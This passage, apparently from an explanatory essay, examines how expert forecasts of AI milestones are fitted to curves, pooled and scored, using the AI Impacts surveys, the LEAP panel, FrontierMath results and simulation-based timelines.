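In these bad fits, the curve passed almost exactly through the median and either the 10% or the 90% point, but missed the other by a wide margin. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted gamma distribution gave just over 99.98%, which changed her odds from nine to one to about 7,000 to one.

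The cause lies in how the analysts measured a miss. Write pᵢ for a stated probability and qᵢ for the probability that the fitted curve gives on the same date. Grace and colleagues minimised the squared error:

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

A curve can't rise above 100%, so if it passes above a stated 90%, it misses by at most 10 percentage points, and the squared error is at most 0.01. Once the curve is at 99%, raising it to 99.98% adds almost nothing to that error. The same holds for a curve that passes below a stated 10%. At the median, the curve can miss by up to 50 points in either direction, for a squared error of up to 0.25. Least squares therefore tends to keep the curve close to the median, even if it then fits an outer point poorly.

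Adamczewski prefers the log loss:

−Σ [ pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ) ]

Like the squared error, the log loss is smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. But it grows without limit as the curve approaches 0% or 100% at a point where the respondent gave a less extreme probability. Moving a stated 90% to the gamma's 99.98% adds 0.56 to the loss, while moving a stated 50% to 60% adds only 0.02, even though the squared errors are almost identical.

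A respondent who gives 10% within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 40 shows what each measure does to the curve.

| | Within 5 years | Within 10 | Within 40 | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 10% | 50% | 90% | 40 years |
| Gamma, least squares | 10% | 50% | 99.99% | 18 years |
| Gamma, log loss | 17% | 38% | 93% | 36 years |

The least-squares curve matches the respondent's first two answers but not her last. She gave a one-in-ten chance to waiting more than 40 years, and the curve puts it at about one in 8,000. The log-loss curve has a believable tail, but it moves her median from 10 years to more than 13 and nearly doubles her probability for the next five years.

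So the log loss isn't better for every purpose. Adamczewski is right that a change from 90% to 99.98% is a huge change of belief. But a planner who cares about the next decade would be better off with the least-squares curve for this respondent, since it reproduces both of her early answers. A curve with two parameters generally can't match three answers, and changing the measure of error only changes which answers it fits badly.

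### Curves that pass through all three

Adamczewski's solution is a set of "flexible" distributions that he developed over several years. These smooth, interpolated curves match any number of stated points exactly and can have a lower bound, an upper bound or both. He argues that overriding someone's answers needs a theoretical reason, and that the earlier analyses gave none for choosing the gamma distribution, whose hazard rate levels off.

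The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't inspect the rule that turns three points into a curve. They can't prove, for example, that it never adds a dip to points that pass the single-peak test. But Adamczewski published the fitted curves for the survey, so anyone can check his pooled results, and a website lets people see how the curves behave.

He adds that he knows of no family with three adjustable numbers that fits any three points. Johnson-type curves with a lower bound at today's date do fit any three dates given for 10%, 50% and 90%, and their formula is public. But they require probabilities placed symmetrically around the median, so they don't work for the fixed-year group, where a typical set of answers is 10%, 30% and 50%. For those answers, an analyst could use a monotone cubic up to the last point, then choose a tail and state that choice.

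Neither approach deals fully with respondents who answer 0% or 100%. In the fixed-year group, at least 15% of respondents gave a 0% chance of HLMI within ten years. Some of them probably rounded a small probability down to zero, and fitting a curve exactly to their answers turns that rounding into certainty.

### Large errors that barely move the average

The choice of curve made very little difference to the pooled result. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with his flexible curves, the Weibull and a generalised gamma, and tried both measures of error for the standard families, all without dramatic effect. He is highly confident in the switch to flexible curves but rates its numerical impact as minimal. He rates the impact of his change of pooling method as high, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

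| Question | Curves and pooling | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined | Flexible, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The last row changes the question, the curves and the pooling method at once, so the table alone can't show which change caused the difference. In the separate comparisons, nearly all of the difference comes from the question and the pooling.

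Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why the bad fits matter so little, especially since some of the errors lean in one direction. Most of the explanation is that the error in an average of probabilities is the average of the individual errors. Errors in opposite directions cancel, and even errors in the same direction shrink when averaged, because most respondents' curves fit well. Suppose the gamma curve turns a stated 90% into 99.98% for 15% of respondents and fits everyone else perfectly. The pooled probability then rises by 15% of about 10 points, or about 1.5 points.

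This close to 100%, a 777-fold change in odds changes the probability by only 10 percentage points, so it has little effect on the mean probability. A pooling method that works with odds would be much more sensitive. If everyone in the group had said 90%, the same errors in 15% of the curves would multiply the pooled odds by 2.7 and raise the pooled probability from 90% to 96%.

When a forecast is used alone, other respondents' errors can't offset the error in its fitted curve. For the respondent with dates of 5, 10 and 40 years, the curve puts the 90% date 22 years too early. Adamczewski's finding is a good reason not to worry about the gamma when reading the survey's headline dates, but it doesn't support fitting a gamma to one person's three numbers.

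### Ways to pool

Grace and colleagues pool the responses by taking the mean probability for each year. The median is instead the middle probability. The geometric mean of odds converts each person's probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of all n people's odds, and converts the result back to a probability.

Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. The mean is 5.5%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean of those odds (the square root of their product) is about 1 to 30, or a probability of 3.2%. If the more sceptical person says 0.1% instead, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds drops by two thirds. The median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so the table adds a third person to show how the median differs.

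| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10%, 40% | 17.0% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |

A pooled forecast should respond to the difference between 1% and 0.1% only if the person who said 0.1% had grounds for it. The arithmetic mean barely changes between the two answers, so it loses information if she did. The geometric mean of odds changes much more, so her answer can dominate the group's forecast even if she was only being emphatic.

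The geometric mean of odds doesn't work on the survey data because it can't handle answers of 0% and 100%. A single 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and if a group contains both, the pooled probability is undefined. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme probabilities with milder ones before pooling. When he raised answers below about 10% to that level and lowered answers above about 90% to that level, the result roughly matched the ordinary mean of the original answers.

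He considers that an extreme degree of distrust, since the survey asked for 10% and 90% dates. It looks more reasonable given the record of expert panels, in which true values fall outside experts' 90% ranges several times as often as they should. An answer of 1% from an untested respondent should therefore probably be treated as a higher probability.

If the analyst averages dates instead of probabilities, a few enormous answers can dominate the result. Such answers raised the mean 50% date for FAOL to 784,000 years. The median isn't affected by them, and it gives the same pooled curve whether the analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof.

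For an odd number of people with continuous, rising curves, taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the median date for each probability. The median probability at date t is at least p exactly when more than half of the people give at least p by then. Those people all reach probability p by date t, so this happens exactly when the median date for p is no later than t. With an even number of people, there are two middle values, and averaging them can make the two curves differ slightly.

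The median also produces a narrower distribution than the mean. In Adamczewski's comparisons, the median gave lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years. The mean's wider distribution is why its 80% date for FAOL is so remote. If a quarter of respondents give almost no chance of full automation for centuries, the mean can't rise above about 75% in that time, however sure everyone else is. The median doesn't depend on how low those answers are.

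For the early years, using the median works against caution. In the combined results, the median probability of automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of the respondents gave more than 60%. A planner who wants to be ready for an early arrival should use the mean, or at least look at the whole range of answers. Publishing that range is probably Adamczewski's most useful recommendation. Around the pooled curve, he shades the middle half of the individual curves, a band that runs from 1% to 60% for 2048. Grace and colleagues' charts instead show a few dozen randomly chosen curves and a 95% confidence interval for the mean. That interval is narrow because there are so many respondents, and a careless reader could mistake it for agreement among them.

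### Two peaks that nobody believes in

Averaging probabilities can also produce a forecast with two peaks when each respondent's distribution has only one. Suppose one respondent has a bell-shaped distribution centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and another has one centred on 2065 with a standard deviation of 10. The average of their distributions gives a per-year probability of 4% in 2035, which falls to 0.6% in 2048 and rises to 2% in 2065.

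The dip is correct for a planner who thinks either respondent could be right and can't tell which. She should prepare for arrival in the 2030s or the 2060s and treat the years in between as relatively unlikely. But it would be wrong to report that experts expect a lull in the 2040s, because neither of them does. To check a dip in a pooled curve, the analyst should look at whether the individual curves have it too, rather than ask whether anyone believes in it, as she would for a personal forecast.

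The survey answers on FAOL are split in this way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near 100%. For HLMI, he found much milder disagreement, with no strong division into camps.

When a group is sharply divided, one person's answer can change the median a lot. If 51 people give 5% for some year and 50 give 95%, the median is 5%. If one person then switches from 5% to 95%, the median becomes 95%, while the mean rises by less than one percentage point. Opinion on FAOL was so divided that the median can depend on which few people happened to reply, so the mean or the full spread of answers is the safer summary.

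### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Nobody can yet score the researchers' dates for HLMI, but the survey also asks about narrower milestones. The 2016 wave included 32, such as transcribing speech, beating human players at Atari games and writing a song that could reach the top forty. In principle, an analyst could use these milestones to find out which question format gave more accurate forecasts.

In 2023 one forecaster scored the 2016 milestone predictions with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster could score the fixed-probability answers because many of the years respondents had named were already past, but couldn't directly score the fixed-year answers because the earliest date in those questions was 2026.

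A reader suggested interpolating with a constant hazard, and expected the fixed-year answers to score worse. If someone gave a probability p for ten years, a constant hazard implies a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^0.7 after seven. A straight line, which would also work according to the analysis, gives 0.7 × p. For a stated 80%, the constant hazard gives 68% after seven years and the straight line gives 56%. If the milestone had been reached by then, the Brier scores would be 0.11 and 0.19, so using the straight line would nearly double the respondent's penalty, even though she chose neither curve.

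Grace and colleagues report that, over all the milestones, the fixed-year format gave systematically later predictions in 2016, as it did in the later waves. In a sample of ten forecasts on a ten-year scale, the fixed-year format gave later predictions in five, the same in three and earlier ones in two. A split of five to two could easily be chance, so there is some doubt about whether the format shifted these ten forecasts much.

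The ten-year date has now arrived, so an analyst can score the fixed-year answers without fitting a curve. The sum of the fixed-year respondents' ten-year probabilities for the 32 milestones is the number they expected AI to reach by 2026, which the analyst can compare with the number reached. Scoring the fixed-probability answers at that date requires a curve, except where a respondent named a date ten years away.

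The comparison would still be open to dispute, because someone has to decide whether AI has met each milestone. The 32 milestones are also not independent, because a general advance in machine learning brings many of them forward together. The decade from 2016 to 2026 is therefore closer to a single trial. Fixed-probability questions produce earlier dates, which score well in any decade when AI progresses faster than researchers expect. If the group asked those questions scores better, the format may have drawn out people's beliefs more accurately, or it may have biased their answers toward early dates in a decade when progress happened to be fast. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the formats on forecasts from other fields, including some where progress was slower than the experts expected.

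## A standing panel, and forecasters who give whole curves

AI Impacts surveys a new list of authors in each wave, so a change in the date it reports can mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers replied. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by questioning the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three waves, in which 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists took part. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

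In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The top of the scale, 10, is an impact comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so a change in who replied can't explain the rises.

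### From three quantiles to a pooled curve

For an uncertain quantity, such as the best score on a test, LEAP asks each person for 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The survey software is designed to reject quantiles that are out of order. If someone later edits a forecast so that its quantiles are out of order, the analysts drop that person's answer to the question. They also adjust impossible values, such as a future record below the current one. These checks affect fewer than 1% of forecasts.

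Once the true value is known, LEAP scores each quantile separately. If someone gives the value x for the quantile at probability q, and the true value is y, the penalty is

- q × (y − x) if y is above x
- (1 − q) × (x − y) if y is below x

At the 75% quantile, each point by which the answer is too low costs 0.75, and each point by which it is too high costs 0.25. This makes honesty the best policy. Raising x slightly adds 1 − q per point to the penalty if the true value is below x and saves q per point if it is above. The expected cost and saving are equal when

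(1 − q) × P(y < x) = q × P(y > x)

which holds when P(y < x) is exactly q.

The first wave asked about FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. For the best score by the end of 2025, the median expert gave quantiles of 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%. The result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The penalties for those three answers are 4.35, 4.85 and 0.15, which total 9.35. Answers of 35%, 40% and 45% would have had a total penalty of 2.85.

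This score uses only the stated quantiles, so unlike most of the tests that Rongen and colleagues compared, it doesn't depend on a fitted curve. It gives forecasters an incentive to be honest, but Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe.

LEAP does need a curve to combine people's forecasts. The analysts use least squares to fit a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one limit. They then average the individual distributions, giving more weight to groups that are underrepresented among the respondents.

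Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails, because the curves have to extend below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile. Those two regions contain half of each person's probability.

For FrontierMath, the formula adds a strange feature. The median expert's quantiles for the end of 2030 were 51.6%, 75% and 93%. A beta distribution with parameters of about 1.55 and 0.67 comes within roughly two percentage points of all three probabilities, but its density rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. It gives about a 6% chance of a score above 99%, whereas spreading the top quarter of the probability evenly between 93% and 100% would give less than 4%. The experts' three answers don't specify how likely a near-perfect score is.

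The pooled distribution is wider than a typical expert's own. One question asked what share of American work hours people would spend using generative AI in 2030. The median answers for the 25% and 75% quantiles were 9% and 28%, but the same quantiles of the pooled distribution were 7.3% and 34.6%. The pooled variance has two parts:

pooled variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's averages

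Across all the questions with quantiles, the two parts were 49% and 51% of the variance. A reader who treats the median expert's range as the range of expert opinion therefore misses about half the variance. Murphy and colleagues add that the pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. Averaging several well-calibrated forecasts gives one that is no longer well calibrated.

### The date for AGI

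In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance, with a 25% quantile of 2039, a median of 2050 and a 75% quantile of 2065. Those dates assume that the panel agrees before 2100, so the overall probabilities are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

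| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the stated values for 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those values puts this around 2057, and a gamma curve gives nearly the same year. Someone who says experts give AGI even odds of arriving by 2050 is therefore about seven years too early.

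The choice of curve matters much more for the next few years. The table gives the probability for 2030, counting whole years from 2026. All four curves come within about two percentage points of the three stated probabilities.

| Curve | By 2030, if the panel agrees before 2100 | By 2030, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| Beta, ending in 2100 | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Gamma | 4.2% | 3.3% |
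| Lognormal | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The beta suits this question better than the gamma because the condition limits the date to 2100 at the latest, and the gamma puts about 4% of the conditional probability after that. But the answers support the beta's early years no better than those of the other distributions, since the earliest date they include is 2039. A planner worried about 2030 needs an earlier quantile, which LEAP has reported for another dated event. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives that event's 5% and 50% points.

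Multiplying the median answers also assumes that they fit together, and they may not describe any one expert. Take three invented experts:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Second expert | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Third expert | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median of the column | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the two answers multiply to 40%, but the median expert's overall probability is 20%. The right order is to multiply each person's answers and then take the median. Readers who have only the published medians should treat 20%, 40% and 60% as approximate.

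Forecasters are also predicting when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which may not be when it arrives. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument on the panel, should answer 2050. The panel might also agree before a system meets the full definition. LEAP is a three-year project, so a vote in 2050 would require someone to reconvene a panel.

An earlier LEAP question caused a similar confusion. It asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The experts' average answer was 23%, and the first version of the report described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will, and who therefore sees no chance of a majority. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting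 Research Institute reworded its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

### How early forecasts compare with events

Results are already available for some of the panel's forecasts about mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more. Todd himself had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

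| Best FrontierMath score by | Median expert's 25% quantile | 50% | 75% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 94% by September 2026 |

The score for 2025 fell just inside the median expert's middle range. Nine months later, models had passed the 75th percentile for the end of 2030.

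This comparison needs some care because the problems in the test have changed. LEAP asked about the three easier tiers as they stood in April 2025, before Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier. Todd's figure most likely covers the same three tiers, since he made his forecasts for 2026 in March 2025. But in May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the revised set, released in June. Of the 300 problems in the three tiers, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed five.

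If a third of the original answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on the original set. A score of 94% must then come from the corrected set, and would correspond to about 63% on the original. Before the correction, the best result was close to the experts' median for 2027. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

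Under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the institute should try to have models tested on the original set. The median forecast of 75% by 2030 could then turn out to be too high, because no model can score 75% on a test with so many errors in its answer key. Yet the experts clearly underestimated how quickly AI would learn to solve such problems. They couldn't have known about the errors, so the corrected test is a better measure of what they were trying to forecast.

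On that measure, the choice of curve hardly matters. The best score to date can't fall, so the experts' median for September 2026 must lie between their medians for the end of 2025 (31%) and the end of 2027 (55%). A straight line gives about 40%. No curve can give more than 55%, which is 39 points below the actual score.

The shape of the tail matters a little more, but the experts' main error was in the centre of their distributions. A beta distribution fitted to the answers for the end of 2027 gives about a 1% chance of a score above 94%. Spreading the top quarter of the probability evenly between 70% and 100% gives 5%. Someone who used the second curve would have been less surprised, but would still have planned for a much slower decade.

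Individual experts differed widely, though. About 23% had a median of at least 90% for 2030, and a quarter had a median of 60% or less. The median expert's curve doesn't show that a sizeable group made forecasts much closer to what happened.

A forecast about software points the same way. The panel forecast the 80% time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in human expert time, that an AI completes four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

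These results do not show that the experts are badly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster sees one result in four land above her 75% quantile. The probability that three independent results all do so is 1 in 64, but if a single cause pushes all three up together, it is close to 1 in 4. The same score has overtaken the FrontierMath forecasts for both 2027 and 2030, and the advances in reasoning that raised it probably also helped with long software tasks. All of these results come from about a year and a half of unusually fast progress in mathematics and programming. They are good evidence that the panel underestimated the speed of progress in those fields, but weak evidence about the width of its ranges in general.

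They do give a reason to be wary of the panel's AGI dates. Faster progress in mathematics doesn't imply equally fast progress in every office job, but an expert who has been surprised several times in one direction should check whether her AGI date depends on the assumptions behind those surprises. If it does, she should move the whole curve, because changing the formula for its tail won't correct the error.

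### Two scenarios in one curve

Forecasters can also give the whole curve. In a 2020 thread on the forum LessWrong, people forecast the arrival of AGI by putting probabilities into bins of years with an online tool, which showed them the distribution. Before posting, they could fix any feature they hadn't intended. The bin boundaries may have influenced their answers, as they do in experiments, but nobody had to guess what they believed about the years between three points.

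The AI researcher Ethan Perez built his curve from two scenarios. He gave a 25% chance to AGI based on existing methods, arriving between 2024 and 2037, and a 75% chance to AGI that needed later breakthroughs. The resulting curve had a sharp early peak, which Perez defended when another participant challenged it.

A rough calculation shows where such a peak comes from. Suppose the breakthroughs are equally likely to succeed in any year from 2021 to 2100, which gives 0.94% per year. Suppose also that the dates for existing methods follow a bell curve with 90% of its probability between the start of 2024 and the end of 2037. Existing methods then add 2.3% per year at their peak, around 2031, which brings the total to about 3.3%, three and a half times the level from breakthroughs alone. If the window for existing methods were twice as wide, the total would peak at 2.1%.

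The height of the peak therefore depends on how precisely a forecaster can date the success of existing methods, if they succeed. A narrow window makes sense for someone who thinks developers will soon have scaled these methods as far as money and computing power allow, because by then the methods will have either worked or failed. It makes less sense for someone who expects developers to keep finding cheap improvements for decades, though neither person needs to change the 25%.

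Giving the scenarios separately also lets others disagree with one part and keep the rest. A reader who accepts Perez's window but thinks existing methods have a 50% chance can recalculate the curve in a minute. Given only 10%, 50% and 90% dates, that reader would have to guess which part of the curve came from which belief.

Someone in the thread also objected to curves that always peak at the present date. If a forecaster always gives the coming year a higher probability than any later one, each year seems the most likely until it passes.

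This is consistent. A forecaster with a constant hazard of 3% a year gives the coming year a 3% chance of being the year AGI arrives, the next year 2.9%, and the one after 2.8%, because AGI may already have arrived by then. If the first year passes without AGI, she gives the following year 3%. Such a year never surprises her, and her median is always about 23 years away. Davidson's simplest models, in which the hazard falls with every failure, also peak in the first year.

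The objection does hold against a forecaster who believes research is getting closer to its goal. Her hazard should be rising, and if it rises quickly enough, the most likely arrival year is in the future. To see which case applies, an interviewer can ask what curve she expects to draw in five years if AGI hasn't arrived by then and nothing else has surprised her. That curve should be the remaining part of today's curve, scaled up so that its total probability is one. If she expects to draw something else, one of the two curves doesn't represent what she believes.

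### Curves from a simulation

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gets its curves from a computer model. One of its main milestones is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The original model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Effective compute is the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms that get more out of each unit. The forecasters get a distribution from the model in four steps:

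1. They give a range of plausible values to each uncertain input, such as the effective compute required and how quickly it will grow.
2. The computer draws one value for each input and works out when the milestone arrives.
3. It repeats this many times with new draws.
4. The share of runs that have reached the milestone by a given date is the cumulative probability for that date.

The forecaster doesn't need to interpolate, and the share of runs that never reach the milestone within the simulated period gives the probability that it never arrives. She can also see what her curve will look like if the milestone hasn't arrived by 2029, by deleting the runs in which it arrived earlier and looking at the rest.

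The curve's shape depends on two things, which a simplified version of such a model makes clear. Let C(t) be the growth in effective compute by time t, and let g be the density of the forecaster's distribution for the growth required. The per-year probability is then

f(t) = g(C(t)) × (growth rate of C at time t)

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every year for four years, and then takes two years for each further tenfold increase. The forecaster thinks an Automated Coder probably needs four tenfold increases from today's level, with 10% and 90% quantiles of two and six. Her uncertainty about the requirement is symmetrical, but her uncertainty about the date is skewed towards later years, because two, four and six tenfold increases take two, four and eight years.

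| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold increases required | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Years until arrival | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Years until arrival, if two more increases are required | 4 | 8 | 12 |

In the last row, after bad news, the forecaster is as sure about the requirement as before, but the gap between her 10% and 90% dates grows from six years to eight because more of the remaining growth now falls in the slow period. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project described the same effect in its own model, saying that the forecasters might become less confident if timelines come to look longer, because computation and human labour will both grow more slowly further into the future.

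The formula also shows why the per-year probability can change suddenly. When growth halves after four years, the per-year probability halves too, from about 26% to 13%. Cotra's readers objected to this kind of sudden drop at 2040, and a model that draws a different slowdown date for each run will smooth it out. A model can also produce a real dip. If growth returned to its earlier rate two years after the slowdown, perhaps because AI had begun to speed up research, the per-year probability would fall to about 10% and then jump to 21%. Unlike the dip in Cotra's forecast, this one would have a cause that readers could inspect and dispute.

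Small bumps can be random noise, however. If two neighbouring years each have a true probability of 5%, their simulated probabilities will typically differ by about one percentage point with 1,000 runs and about 0.3 points with 10,000. Before interpreting a bump, the analyst should rerun the simulation with new random draws to see whether the bump remains.

The forecasters use judgement to adjust the model's output for things it leaves out, and how they adjust it affects the curve. Moving every date by the same number of years can create an early bump when forecasts get shorter, as it probably did in Cotra's update. Multiplying all the waiting times by the same factor avoids this, because a curve with one peak still has one peak afterwards and no probability ends up in the past.

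A doubt about the model itself calls for a mixture instead. Suppose the forecaster in the table thinks there is a 20% chance that the model leaves out a serious obstacle. If it does, she expects a median wait of 15 years, with 10% and 90% quantiles of 5 and 45. Combining the two scenarios raises her overall median only from 4 years to 4.8 but raises her 90% quantile from 8 years to 15, so adjusting only the median would miss most of the effect of her doubt.

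The group's published dates changed quickly during 2026. In the first quarter, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Their next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also reported that improvements to the model and its evidence had left the forecasters somewhat more confident. In the Q3.5 update, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI better than top human experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

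The LEAP experts' median answers imply only a 1% to 6% chance, depending on the curve, that most of the panel will agree by 2030 that AGI exists. Part of the gap between this forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues comes from the time the panel might take to agree, and part from the months between the two forecasts. But Lifland and colleagues' milestone is in some ways harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, which has to beat only the 90th-percentile professional, so most of the gap must come from different beliefs about how fast AI is progressing.
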